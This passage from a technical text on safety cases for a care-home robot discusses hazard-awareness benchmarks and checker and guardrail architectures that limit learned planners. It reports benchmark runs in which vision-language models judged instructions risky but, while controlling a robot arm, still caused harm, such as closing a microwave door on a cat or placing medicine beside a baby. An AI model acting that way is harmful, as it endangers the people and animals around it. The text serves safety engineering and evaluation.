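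This requirement makes the robot less useful and passes some of the risk to other people. If each of the 40 residents has four hot drinks a day, and an assistant needs one minute to carry each cup from the shelf to the table, this takes 2 hours 40 minutes of staff time a day. If the home does not provide that time, residents will fetch the drinks themselves, some holding a walking frame with one hand and a hot cup with the other. More people might then be scalded, even though the robot's safety case would look better.

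The makers should therefore ask who will do the work the robot no longer does. Staff can lay cutlery for everyone before lunch, so restricting the robot from doing it is reasonable. But the robot should not be limited to delivering tea to a shelf unless an assistant is there to take it.

### Requiring an outcome instead of an action

The makers can also specify what the robot must achieve or avoid without specifying how. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous excavator that must never exceed its maximum tilting angle, whatever the cause. The table shows both kinds of requirement for the care home.

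| Danger | Requirement on an action | Requirement on an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hot tea near a resident | The robot shall not extend its arm over a seated person's legs | The robot shall not spill hot liquid on a person |
| A resident standing in the corridor | The robot shall keep the separation distance for its current speed | The robot shall not cause a person to fall |
| A knife on the floor | The robot shall stop and call staff within 10 seconds | Nobody shall step on or pick up the knife before staff arrive |
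| A fire alarm | The robot shall move to within 10 cm of a wall | The robot shall leave a passage at least 1 m wide |

The requirements in the right-hand column cover causes that nobody listed. For example, if there is a chair opposite, a robot that moves to the wall during a fire alarm meets the action requirement but fails the outcome requirement. The outcome requirement also lets the robot choose another solution, such as backing into an empty alcove.

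Required outcomes are harder to verify than required actions. A tester can check in an afternoon whether the robot moves to within 10 cm of a wall. To check that it does not cause falls, the makers need evidence from many people and situations, and they cannot ethically run trials in which elderly people are knocked over. They also have to decide what counts as causing a fall when a startled resident steps backwards and trips over her walking frame. Some outcomes are beyond the robot's control. It can call staff and wait beside a knife, but it cannot stop a determined resident from picking the knife up.

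It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of requirement for the same danger. The robot should keep its separation distance because that is testable and prevents many collisions. The makers should also require that it not cause falls, and treat any fall it causes as a failure even if it kept its distance. With only the distance requirement, a run could pass even if the robot pulled a dog's lead tight and brought down the child holding it. The outcome requirement would make that run a failure, which the robot could avoid only by recognising the lead as a danger in time.

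## Showing that the robot recognises hazards as it works

The care-home robot has to detect the dog's lead, the dog and the child, work out that driving between them could pull the lead tight across the child's shins, and stop while there is still room. Engineers can call this hazard awareness, meaning the robot's own ability to recognise a danger and act on it as it works. The safety case needs separate claims about detection, understanding and action, because they fail in different ways and need different evidence.

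| Claim | Example of a failure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the robot registers the people and objects around it | The camera software misses a resident half hidden by a door frame | Miss rates for each kind of person and object |
| Understanding: the robot classes a dangerous situation as dangerous | The software registers a sleeping resident's hand on the table but treats it as no obstacle to putting down hot tea | Tests on dangerous and harmless scenes |
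| Action: the robot responds in time | The software flags the hand after the gripper has opened | Measured time from the event to the response |

Evidence that a robot rarely fails to detect people does not show that it would keep medicine away from a confused resident. Even a model that describes the danger perfectly may be too slow to prevent it.

### Laser scanners and learned detectors

A safety laser scanner sweeps pulses of infrared light across a plane and times their reflections. If anything enters a zone that engineers have set around the robot, whether a person or a laundry basket, the scanner triggers a stop. Manufacturers sell these scanners with a level d rating, because each one monitors its own electronics and stops the robot when it finds a fault. Engineers can list a scanner's blind spots and test each one.

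A learned detector is a neural network trained on labelled pictures to draw a box around each person in a camera image and give the box a confidence score. The robot's software ignores boxes that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed people but more false alarms. A camera can pick up things outside a scanner's plane, such as a hand on the floor or the edge of a table. But the network's misses may depend on combinations of clothing, posture and light that nobody can list beforehand, so the makers can only estimate how often they happen. A performance level for the camera would not cover these misses.

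The makers of the care-home robot would therefore do best to let a scanner trigger the basic stop. If they also want to claim that the robot avoids people outside the scanner's plane, they have to argue that the network is good enough.

### Arguing for a learned detector with AMLAS

AMLAS, the companion to SACE for machine learning, gives a method for this argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published its first version. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it through a detector for stop signs. For a person detector in the care home, its six stages would work like this:

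1. **Scope.** The makers decide which of the robot's safety requirements depend on the detector, such as registering a person early enough to stop.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into figures that they can test. For stop signs, engineers begin with how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They allow for the camera taking many images of each sign, and arrive at correct detection in 95% of images within 80 m. A second requirement limits false detections to 1% of images. The figures must hold across a stated range of rain, fog and glare.
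3. **Data.** The makers show that their pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures of pedestrians in a street would not be relevant enough. The robot needs pictures from its own camera height that include wheelchairs and people on the floor, in every kind of light, with a correct box around each person.
4. **Training.** Developers record why they chose a particular network and training method, and test candidate networks on data they have set aside.
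5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen network on pictures that the developers have never used. They deliberately include many difficult cases.
6. **Deployment.** The makers repeat the tests on the robot's own computer, which may store the network's weights less precisely, and monitor the detector in service.

At each stage, the makers produce something an assessor can inspect and trace back to a hazard. AMLAS does not supply the figures, though, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures as an open question. They developed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release, and exclude generative models such as large language models from its primary scope. The makers could use it for a person detector, but would have to adapt it considerably for a model that judges whether a scene is dangerous.

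In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues carried out the whole process for a pedestrian emergency brake in a car simulator. They limited the operational domain to a country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, yet the safety case still needed 34 documents, data sets and other items. A radar detects an object ahead, and a network classifies it as a pedestrian or not. A second network rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The table gives the results on the independent verification data.

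| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 50 m with a missed pedestrian | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the system needed the check. But the check also rejected real pedestrians, which made misses about 18 times as common. On the developers' test data, the check had raised misses only from 0.28% to 0.31%. This is good evidence for testing on separate data, since the problem was almost invisible in the developers' figures.

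The system passed because its limits were loose. Borg and colleagues adapted them largely from earlier research, and an assessor would want to know how a 7% miss rate follows from an acceptable number of accidents. They also designed the detector only for upright people. In the developers' test data, it missed the pedestrian in 22% of the images where the person was partly outside the picture. A care-home robot would often face this problem, because people step out of doorways close to it and its camera rarely captures the whole person.

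### What one miss in 10,000 means

To compare a detector with the robot's safety target, the makers need its misses per hour. The sensor trolley in the earlier example had about 13 encounters an hour. A robot that delivers meals spends more of its time among people, so suppose it meets 20 people an hour and fails to register one in 10,000 of them in time to stop:

20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 misses per hour

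This is one miss every 500 hours, or eight a year. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is 2,000 times the limit of one per million hours. To meet the limit on its own, the detector could miss at most one person in 20 million.

Counting every miss as dangerous is too strict, because most people the robot meets are not in its path or will step aside. A separate sensor may also catch what the camera misses. The figures in the next table are guesses, chosen to show how these factors combine.

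| What has to happen | Share of cases | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a person | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1 in 500 hours |
| The person is in the robot's path and does not step aside | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| The laser scanner also fails to register the person | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million hours |

The robot now just meets the limit, which leaves no margin for worn brakes or other failures. Each share also needs its own evidence. The makers could check the figure of 1 in 20 by filming how people move around a slow trolley, but they would need a separate check for residents with walking frames, who may be unable to step aside.

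Multiplying by 1 in 100 is valid only if the scanner misses that share of the people whom the camera misses. This may be true for people who are standing, because their legs cross the scanner's plane whatever they are wearing. But a resident lying on the floor may be mostly below the plane, and a camera detector trained on upright people may miss her too. Suppose a resident lies in the robot's path four times a year, the scanner misses her every time, and the detector misses her one time in ten. That gives one dangerous miss in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit. An average miss rate would hide this because it comes from only four of the robot's 80,000 encounters a year. The makers could reduce the danger with a second scanner near the floor and a bumper that stops the wheels on light contact.

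They might also argue that the detector has many chances to detect each person. If the robot and a walking person approach each other at a combined 2.4 m/s, a camera taking ten images a second captures about 15 images as the gap shrinks from 5 m to the separation distance of 1.48 m. If the detector missed the person in 0.18% of images at random, the chance of missing them in all 15 would be less than one in 10⁴⁰.

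That figure is unreliable because misses come in clusters. In Borg and colleagues' verification data, the detector alone missed the pedestrian at least twice in 0.13% of runs of five images. If misses were independent, the same overall miss rate would have produced about 0.002%, roughly a seventieth as many. Something that hides a person in one image, such as a dark cardigan against a dark door, usually hides them in the next. The makers should therefore measure misses per encounter, not calculate them from misses per image.

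### Finding hazards and judging them

A robot could detect everything in a room and still fail to recognise that a knife beside a confused resident is dangerous. Developers hope that vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can make this kind of judgement. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in the same way.

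Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *HomeSafeBench*, had models inspect simulated rooms. In up to 20 steps, a model could walk, turn, look up or down, and report dangers of fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and harm to children. The test has 1,000 tasks containing 3,000 hazards. Its main score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of reports that are correct and *R* is the share of hazards found. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and a 2026 revision gives these results:

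| Inspector | Reports that were correct | Hazards found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, on 50 of the tasks | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after training for this task | 58.3% | 37.1% | 45.3% |

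The best general-purpose model overlooked seven hazards in ten. The models missed hazards partly because they explored too little. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and preventing it from walking lowered its score by only 2.4 points. The small Qwen model walked more after training and overtook all the larger ones, but it still missed more than six hazards in ten.

The human score comes from one person, and GPT-5.5 both filtered the test scenes and graded the reports, so small differences between models may not mean much. The gap between 34.7% and 98.0% is too large for these weaknesses to explain. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the test would still not show whether a robot notices dangers that its own movements create.

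Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests that more directly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's report on a family of robot models, describes how the benchmark uses hospital injury records to build questions about physical danger. A model might have to choose the most likely injury in a scene or predict the result of an action. The second version added generated videos and tasks with physical constraints. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models performed differently on text than on images and video, and did not reliably keep within the constraints of the robot's body. Smaller models, and those given less computing time to answer, were typically less accurate.

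The same paper suggests that closing these gaps will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels. This seems too optimistic, although better answers would help. If the robot relied on one such answer in each of its 20 encounters an hour, a model that answered 99.9% of these questions correctly would give it a wrong answer every 50 hours on average. Even level a, the weakest, allows no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

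### Warning before it is too late

Despite its similar name, *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) is a separate project, which measures the timing of warnings. Its 438 videos show household robots doing something dangerous. Some come from a physics simulator and others from a video generator, and labels mark when each danger began and when it became unavoidable. A model watches the video and has to raise a warning. A warning scores 100 if it comes after the robot has visibly begun moving towards harm and at least 0.2 seconds before the danger becomes unavoidable. Later warnings score less.

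No model averaged more than 28.4. The top scorer, the small open model InternVL3.5-8B, flagged a danger in 97% of the videos, but in 54% it gave the warning before the danger had begun, and in only 22% the warning fell in the best period. GPT-5.1 scored 21.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18.4. Both date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The high detection rates mean little without the timing, because every video contains a danger and a program that raised the alarm at random moments would also flag nearly all of them. A care-home robot that stopped this often when there was no danger would soon annoy staff enough that they switched the warnings off.

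Pu and colleagues also built a system that combines a small, fast model with a larger, slower one. It scored 24.9 and took 3.10 seconds on average to respond. For the care-home robot, the calculation of separation distance assumed a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Replacing that with 3.1 seconds gives

*S* = 1.6 × (3.1 + 0.4) + 0.8 × 3.1 + 0.16 + 0.2 = 8.4 m

The robot would have to begin reacting when a walking person was still more than 8 m away, which is impossible if the person has just stepped out of a bedroom. Pu and colleagues argue that their system warns 2.39 seconds early on average, which makes up for much of the delay. However, the warning may be shorter in a particular emergency, and someone who stumbles gives no early sign. A model this slow could be used to keep the robot out of a crowded room, but not to trigger an emergency stop.

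### Recognising a risk and acting safely

Watching a video is also different from controlling a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested both judgement and control in the same simulated household scenes. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 scenes in which carrying out an instruction would cause harm and 12 safe scenes with similar actions. A typical instruction is "close the microwave" when a cat is in the path of the door. The researchers rewrote each dangerous instruction in three ways, and a program checked the state of the simulation to decide whether harm had occurred.

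The tests covered 12 vision-language models that controlled a robot arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place". In a separate test, each model only had to answer whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Rated the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
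| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Ten of the 12 models rated more than 87% of the dangerous instructions as risky, but only two refused more than 70% of those instructions when controlling the robot arm. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm mainly because it failed at most tasks. GPT-6 Astra correctly rated closing the microwave door on a cat as risky. When controlling the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but closed the door and hit the cat.

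Part of this gap may arise because asking whether an action is risky directs a model to look for danger, whereas the instructions for controlling the arm did not mention safety. Chang and colleagues also asked about risk only in dangerous scenes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models recognise risk.

The models' written notes give some idea of what went wrong. In 49% of the 1,224 harmful runs, the notes mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. In another 16%, the model noted a danger and tried to work around it, but still caused harm. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby, although its notes described "staying clear of the baby". Telling the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30% across all 12 models, a useful improvement but far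 from enough.

Models did worst with poisons. They refused only 7% of instructions that would put medicine or cleaning products near food or within reach of a baby or kitten, and caused harm in 61% of these runs. In a care home, a resident with dementia might drink from a bottle that the robot has put beside her cup. A limit on speed or force would not help, because the movement itself does not look dangerous.

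The researchers also tested eight vision-language-action models, which output movements directly and cannot refuse in words. These caused less harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. After training on harmless demonstrations, one of them, π0.5, completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%. An assessor should therefore check how often a robot completes its work before accepting a low harm rate.

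LBJ-Bench is a simulation without real heat or breakage, and it counts a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, as harm. Every hazard is present from the start, and 88% of the safe refusals came before the arm had moved, so the results do not show whether a model would stop partway through a task if a new hazard appeared, such as a resident reaching for her cup as the gripper lowers it.

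### Noticing that the robot has left its operational domain

The safety case must also cover what happens if the robot enters conditions that its makers excluded. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no robot can recognise the boundary of its operational domain perfectly, because its sensors do not measure everything that defines the domain. Engineers often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real condition. In one example, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, but its only rain sensor is the one that controls the wipers. The car treats the rapid wiper setting as the boundary, which is acceptable because the wipers reach this setting before the rain reaches the limit.

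The care-home robot would need several such signals:

| Excluded condition | What the robot could use | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | Radio message from the alarm panel | The radio link drops out and no message arrives |
| Power cut | Light sensor | Emergency lights keep the reading above the threshold |
| Being in the lift | Position on its map | An error of one metre puts it on the wrong side of the lift door |
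| A bed being moved | Camera software that detects beds | Linen hides the shape of the bed |
| Contractors at work | A switch that staff operate | Nobody remembers to use it |

Some of these failures have simple remedies. For example, the alarm panel could send a message every few seconds, and the robot could treat a missing message as an alarm.

The robot may also recognise a hazard too late, or switch back and forth between detecting it and not. If the light level hovers around the threshold, the robot may stop and restart every few seconds, which could make it spill tea. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using a margin and keeping the robot in its "outside" state for a minimum time. In their example, a drone that is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. With such a margin, the robot will sometimes stop when it could have carried on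 safely.

Developers are also asked to consider what the robot should do when conditions return to those it was designed for. If a care-home robot starts moving as soon as the fire alarm stops, it may meet residents who are still coming back along the corridor. It would be safer for a member of staff to restart it.

The robot also cannot rely on handing control to a person whenever it leaves its domain. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking control of an autonomous car. At 0.8 m/s, the care-home robot would travel 28 m in that time, so it needs an automatic response while it waits for a care assistant.

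No sensor measures whether the robot has met something its makers never considered, so developers usually rely on a program that detects unfamiliar images. One example is the second network in Borg and colleagues' emergency brake, which compresses each image to a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The network has been trained to do this only for images like its training images, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

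Borg and colleagues switched such a detector off for objects less than 10 m away, because its results for close-up images were highly unreliable. A care-home robot would meet most people within that distance. The detector rejected all the simple shapes they tested it with, including cubes and pyramids, but a coat hanging over a walking frame is a subtler case. Once the detector had rejected an object, the software kept treating that object as unfamiliar, however clear the later images were.

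The right response to an unfamiliar object also depends on the machine. The car did not brake for an unfamiliar object, because braking needlessly at up to 70 km/h can cause a fatal crash. The care-home robot, however, should slow down as if the object were a person. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary encounters, the robot would slow down needlessly about twice in an 11-hour day, which staff could probably tolerate.

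But unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. Harmless Christmas decorations might trigger the detector every day in December, while it could miss a bottle of tablets beside a teacup because the scene is familiar.

### What a benchmark score can support

In a safety case, a benchmark score can support a claim only about the ability the benchmark tests. It is fairly good evidence for choosing one model over another. It can also show that a model is unsuitable. For example, a model that often puts medicine beside a baby in a simulation should not be the only safeguard for a resident with dementia. The test scenes can also suggest hazards the makers have overlooked.

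| Claim about the care-home robot | How far a benchmark supports it |
|---|---|
| The chosen model finds more trip hazards in simulated rooms than the alternatives | Directly |
| The model recognises medicine within a confused resident's reach | Weakly; the makers need tests with the home's own rooms, bottles and camera |
| The robot responds before the separation distance runs out | Not at all, unless the test measures the whole robot's response time |
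| The robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours | Not at all |

A benchmark score cannot give a failure rate per hour because researchers choose scenes for their variety or difficulty, not for how often they occur. Suppose the care-home robot receives an instruction with a hidden danger once a week. With Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate of 24%, it would do something dangerous about 12 times a year. If such an instruction came once every ten years, it would do so about once every 40 years. So the makers also have to find out how often these situations arise in the home.

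Even if a model handled one version of each of the 91 dangerous scenes safely, its true failure rate on similar scenes could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The result would also apply only to the version tested, so the robot's makers need to repeat the test if the supplier updates the model. It would also apply only with the same instructions and time to answer. Chang and colleagues, for instance, used a low reasoning setting wherever a model offered a choice.

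Protection from collisions should therefore not depend on the model's understanding. The makers can use the model to make the robot more cautious, for example by slowing it near someone who looks unsteady, while the scanner still triggers the stop if the model is wrong. No scanner can detect that a bottle of tablets is in the wrong place, so care assistants should carry the medicine until the makers have much better evidence that the model can recognise such hazards.

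## Combining predictable safety software with flexible robot behaviour

In the care-home robot, a laser scanner triggers the stop and a learned model makes the robot more cautious. A few hundred lines of fixed logic can handle the stop by comparing a distance with a limit, and an assessor can read all of them. But the software that recognises a blue mug, understands "the other table, please" and finds a way round a chair has to handle objects, words and rooms that its developers never encountered.

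Verification, which means showing that software meets its requirements, works best on software that is small, stays the same after release and always gives the same output for the same input. A robot with only such software would be of little use in a home where furniture moves and people change their minds, so it also needs more flexible software. Its makers therefore need an architecture, a way of dividing the work between components, in which the residents' safety does not depend entirely on the flexible software.

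### Why nobody can check a large model completely

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into three parts. A perception module turns camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into numbers. A "brain", usually a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, combines them. An action module turns the result into movement. Some action modules pick from a fixed set of small steps. Others start from random noise and refine it into a smooth path, so the same picture and instruction can produce different movements. Many models also plan several movements at a time, so the robot may still be carrying out a plan based on an old image when somebody walks in front of it.

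One such model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take an assessor about 220 years and reveal very little, because no single weight stands for "person" or "stop". Further training would also change the weights.

Exhaustive testing, which means trying every possible input, is just as hopeless:

| Software | Input | Number of different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit that depends on the nearest obstacle | One distance up to 5 m, in steps of 1 cm | 500 |
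| Small network that steers by a coarse laser scan | 11 distances up to 3 m, in steps of 1 cm | About 10²⁷ |
| Vision-language-action model | One colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, without the instruction | A number with more than 362,000 digits |

A tester could finish the first row in an afternoon. The second row would take tens of trillions of years, even at a million tests per second. Most of the images in the last row are meaningless speckle that no camera will ever record, but nobody can list the images that a camera in a care home might record.

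Formal verification uses a program to search mathematically for any input within a stated range that leads to a forbidden output. If the program proves that there is none, the result covers the whole range, and nobody has to test inputs one at a time. But Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) explain in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that the problem is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow explosively with the size of the network. Existing tools can handle only small networks with few inputs. Even with faster computers, to prove that the robot never drives at a resident, somebody would have to define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a resident.

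Engineers have several ways round this:

| Architecture | How it works | What the safety case can claim | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviours only | The robot repeats movements that engineers wrote | Engineers know every movement in advance | The surroundings differ from what the engineers assumed |
| Checker over a complex planner | Separate, simple software limits or replaces commands | Speed, distance or force stays within a limit, whatever the planner commands | The checker has no rule for the hazard, or its sensors miss it |
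| Small verifiable module inside a learned system | A small network chooses the final action, and engineers analyse that network | Most sensor readings cannot lead to a forbidden action | As for the checker, and the proof may have gaps |
| Layered guardrails | One layer screens plans and another limits movements | The robot has protection against more kinds of danger, though some of it is weak | Layers make the same mistakes, or together stop the robot constantly |
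| Safety training | Developers penalise harmful behaviour during training | Harm was rare in the situations tested | The situation is new, and nothing blocks the movement |

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a trade-off between safeguards that cover many dangers weakly and safeguards that enforce a few limits strongly. They are writing mainly about conversational systems, but the trade-off applies equally to robots working near people.

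Fixed behaviours are the easiest to assess. The care-home robot could follow a painted line from the kitchen to 40 marked tables and use the same arm movement at each, and an assessor could watch every movement in a day. But if a resident pulled her table 10 cm closer, the gripper would release the cup over the edge. The spinning kick that hit a boy in Urumqi may well have been a fixed behaviour too. Repeating the same movements is safe only if the surroundings also stay the same, so this architecture suits a factory cell much better than a dining room.

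### How a checker limits the robot's speed

A checker is a simple, separately built component that limits or overrides the commands of the complex one. The separation distance calculated earlier gives the care-home robot a good rule for one. Solving that formula for speed gives the highest speed *v*, in metres per second, at which the robot can still stop before touching a person who is *d* metres away:

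*v* = 2(√(*d* + 0.48) − 1)

If the person is 1.0 m away, the speed limit is 0.43 m/s. If the planner commands 0.8 m/s, whether because it has misread the scene or because its software has crashed, the checker still sends 0.43 m/s to the wheels.

| Distance to the nearest person | Highest speed the checker permits |
|---|---|
| 1.48 m or more | 0.80 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.59 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.43 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.26 m/s |
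| 0.6 m | 0.08 m/s |
| 0.52 m or less | 0 |

The brakes must also be able to slow the robot at least as fast as the limit falls. If somebody walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit drops by at most 1.7 m/s each second, and the brakes can slow the robot by 2 m/s each second. This proof does not depend on the planner, so the safety case can include the claim that the robot keeps to the limit for the measured distance, whatever the planner does. The supplier can therefore replace the planner without invalidating that claim.

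That holds only if every command to the motors passes through the checker. The checker should also have its own processor, power supply and sensor. If it relied on the same camera as the planner, both could miss a person in a dark cardigan standing in front of a dark door.

The Simplex pattern uses a complex controller, a simple one that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the robot as long as the simple one could still bring it to safety. If the next command would make that impossible, the simple controller takes over. On the care-home robot, the simple controller might only brake in a straight line and hold the arm still. The engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the switch, but the switch needs an accurate description of the states from which the simple controller can recover. Those states are harder to describe for an arm holding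 a full cup over a table than for a pair of wheels.

Switching can be abrupt, and hard braking spills tea. A control barrier function can intervene more gently. Engineers choose a quantity *b* that stays positive while the robot is safe. Here it could be the distance to the person minus the separation distance for the robot's current speed. The controller rejects any command that would make *b* shrink faster than *γb* per second, where *γ* is a constant that the engineers set. As *b* approaches zero it can shrink only very slowly, so it never becomes negative. For this robot the rule limits the acceleration *u*:

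*u* ≤ (*γb* − *w* − *v*) / (1 + *v*/2)

In this formula, *w* is the speed at which the person is approaching and *v* is the robot's speed, with distances in metres and times in seconds. If *γ* is 1 and somebody approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot starts to slow when they are 3.9 m away and never brakes harder than about 1 m/s². Under the simpler speed limit, the robot would stay at full speed until the person was 1.48 m away and then have to brake at about 1.7 m/s², which could spill tea from a cup without a lid. But the gentler rule makes the robot slow down for people who are still far down the corridor, and neither rule prevents hard braking when somebody steps out of a doorway.

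### What a checker cannot prevent

The speed limit protects people only from a moving base. If the robot drives between a child and a dog at the permitted speed, the dog's lead can still trip the child. The checker would also let the arm put a bottle of tablets beside a confused resident's cup, because no rule covers tablets. Engineers can add rules for measurable hazards, such as the angle of the tray or the height of the gripper above a seat, but each rule makes the checker larger and harder to verify.

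The checker also depends on its sensors. Suppose a resident bends down to pick up a glove. The scanner measures in a single plane, so it detects her legs 1.0 m from the robot but misses her head, which is 0.6 m away. The checker therefore permits 0.43 m/s when the correct limit is 0.08 m/s. The checker's assumptions about the robot can be wrong too. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², a robot travelling at 0.43 m/s needs a separation distance of 1.39 m, so it may hit a person who is 1.0 m away. The makers can reduce these errors by adding a second sensor and assuming a lower braking rate, but this slows the robot further.

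A checker can also stop the robot so often that staff bypass it. At 20 encounters an hour, the robot has about 220 encounters in an 11-hour day. If one in ten ended in a stop that only staff could clear, someone would have to leave a resident to attend to the robot 22 times a day. A tired care assistant would probably soon leave it in manual mode. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes similar pressure in warehouses, where autonomous forklifts slow to a crawl or stop inside trailers because their sensors mistake cargo and walls for obstacles.

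The robot's makers should measure needless stops during trials and treat a high rate as a safety problem. They can let the robot restart by itself after an ordinary encounter and keep manual restarts for faults and alarms. If staff can bypass the safety checker, the robot should record each bypass and stay at very low speed until someone ends the bypass.

### Putting a small network in charge of the last step

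Corsi, Kim and Fox of the University of California, Irvine, divided the work differently in June 2026. In their system, FEARL, a large model interprets images and instructions, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small neural network. The small network also receives readings from simple safety sensors, and it chooses the action rather than the large model.

For one indoor task, the small network receives 11 laser distances and 16 numbers from a vision-language-action model, and chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. It has two layers of 32 units and about 2,000 weights. Corsi and colleagues analysed whether any possible output from the large model could lead the small network to choose a forbidden action, such as driving forward with an obstacle just ahead. Within the range that passes this analysis, the large model's output can be completely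 wrong without causing the small network to drive into something that the laser has measured.

The analysis divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses sample points to decide which boxes are safe. In the remaining region, a program called a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces any unsafe one. The table gives averages over three training runs, each with 100 test episodes.

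| Simulated task | Inputs certified as safe | Success without and with the shield | Violations without and with the shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot with a custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot with a vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
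| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The shield eliminated violations in every task, but it cut the vision-language-action model's success rate by 12 percentage points even though it replaced only about one action in 90. Corsi and colleagues warn that the action that replaces an unsafe one may not suit the task, and a few bad choices may be enough to leave a robot stuck. The same model had a larger certified region than the custom one, so the size of that region is a poor guide to how much the shield will interfere, which depends on where the robot spends its time.

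The researchers also tested a version of the indoor system on a real wheeled robot. With the shield, the robot never collided in 18 runs and reached its goal in 61.1% of them. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is encouraging because they did not retrain the robot for the real room. But with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

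The guarantee is also weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The simulation analysis aims for 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. If the indoor robot's readings were spread evenly over all possible readings, up to about 0.4% of its decisions could be unsafe, or about one a minute at four decisions a second. The tests found no violations, so the true rate was evidently far lower, but the proof does not establish a rate anywhere near one dangerous failure in a million hours. Real readings are also not spread evenly, so a robot that spends most of its day close to walls and people could encounter the unsafe part of the region more often.

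FEARL would be useful alongside the care-home robot's speed checker but would be a poor replacement for it. The speed rule is simple enough to prove without a neural network, but a small network might be better at choosing a way round a chair. The network could still react only to what the robot's sensors measure, and Corsi and colleagues exclude requirements such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

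### Screening the plan as well as the movement

Hazards like the glass depend on what an object is and who is nearby. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single safeguard can handle both these hazards and collisions. A filter on movement cannot detect that handing somebody a knife is dangerous, and a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision.

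Their design, published in February 2026, has a monitoring layer that estimates risks and two gates that act on those estimates. The decision gate checks a plan before the robot starts. It can reject the plan, request another or ask the user a question. The action gate checks each movement command just before the motors receive it, so it would include the speed checker. If a resident asked the care-home robot to leave a cleaning bottle beside her cup, the decision gate should reject the plan. If she then stood up and walked towards the robot, the action gate should slow it down.

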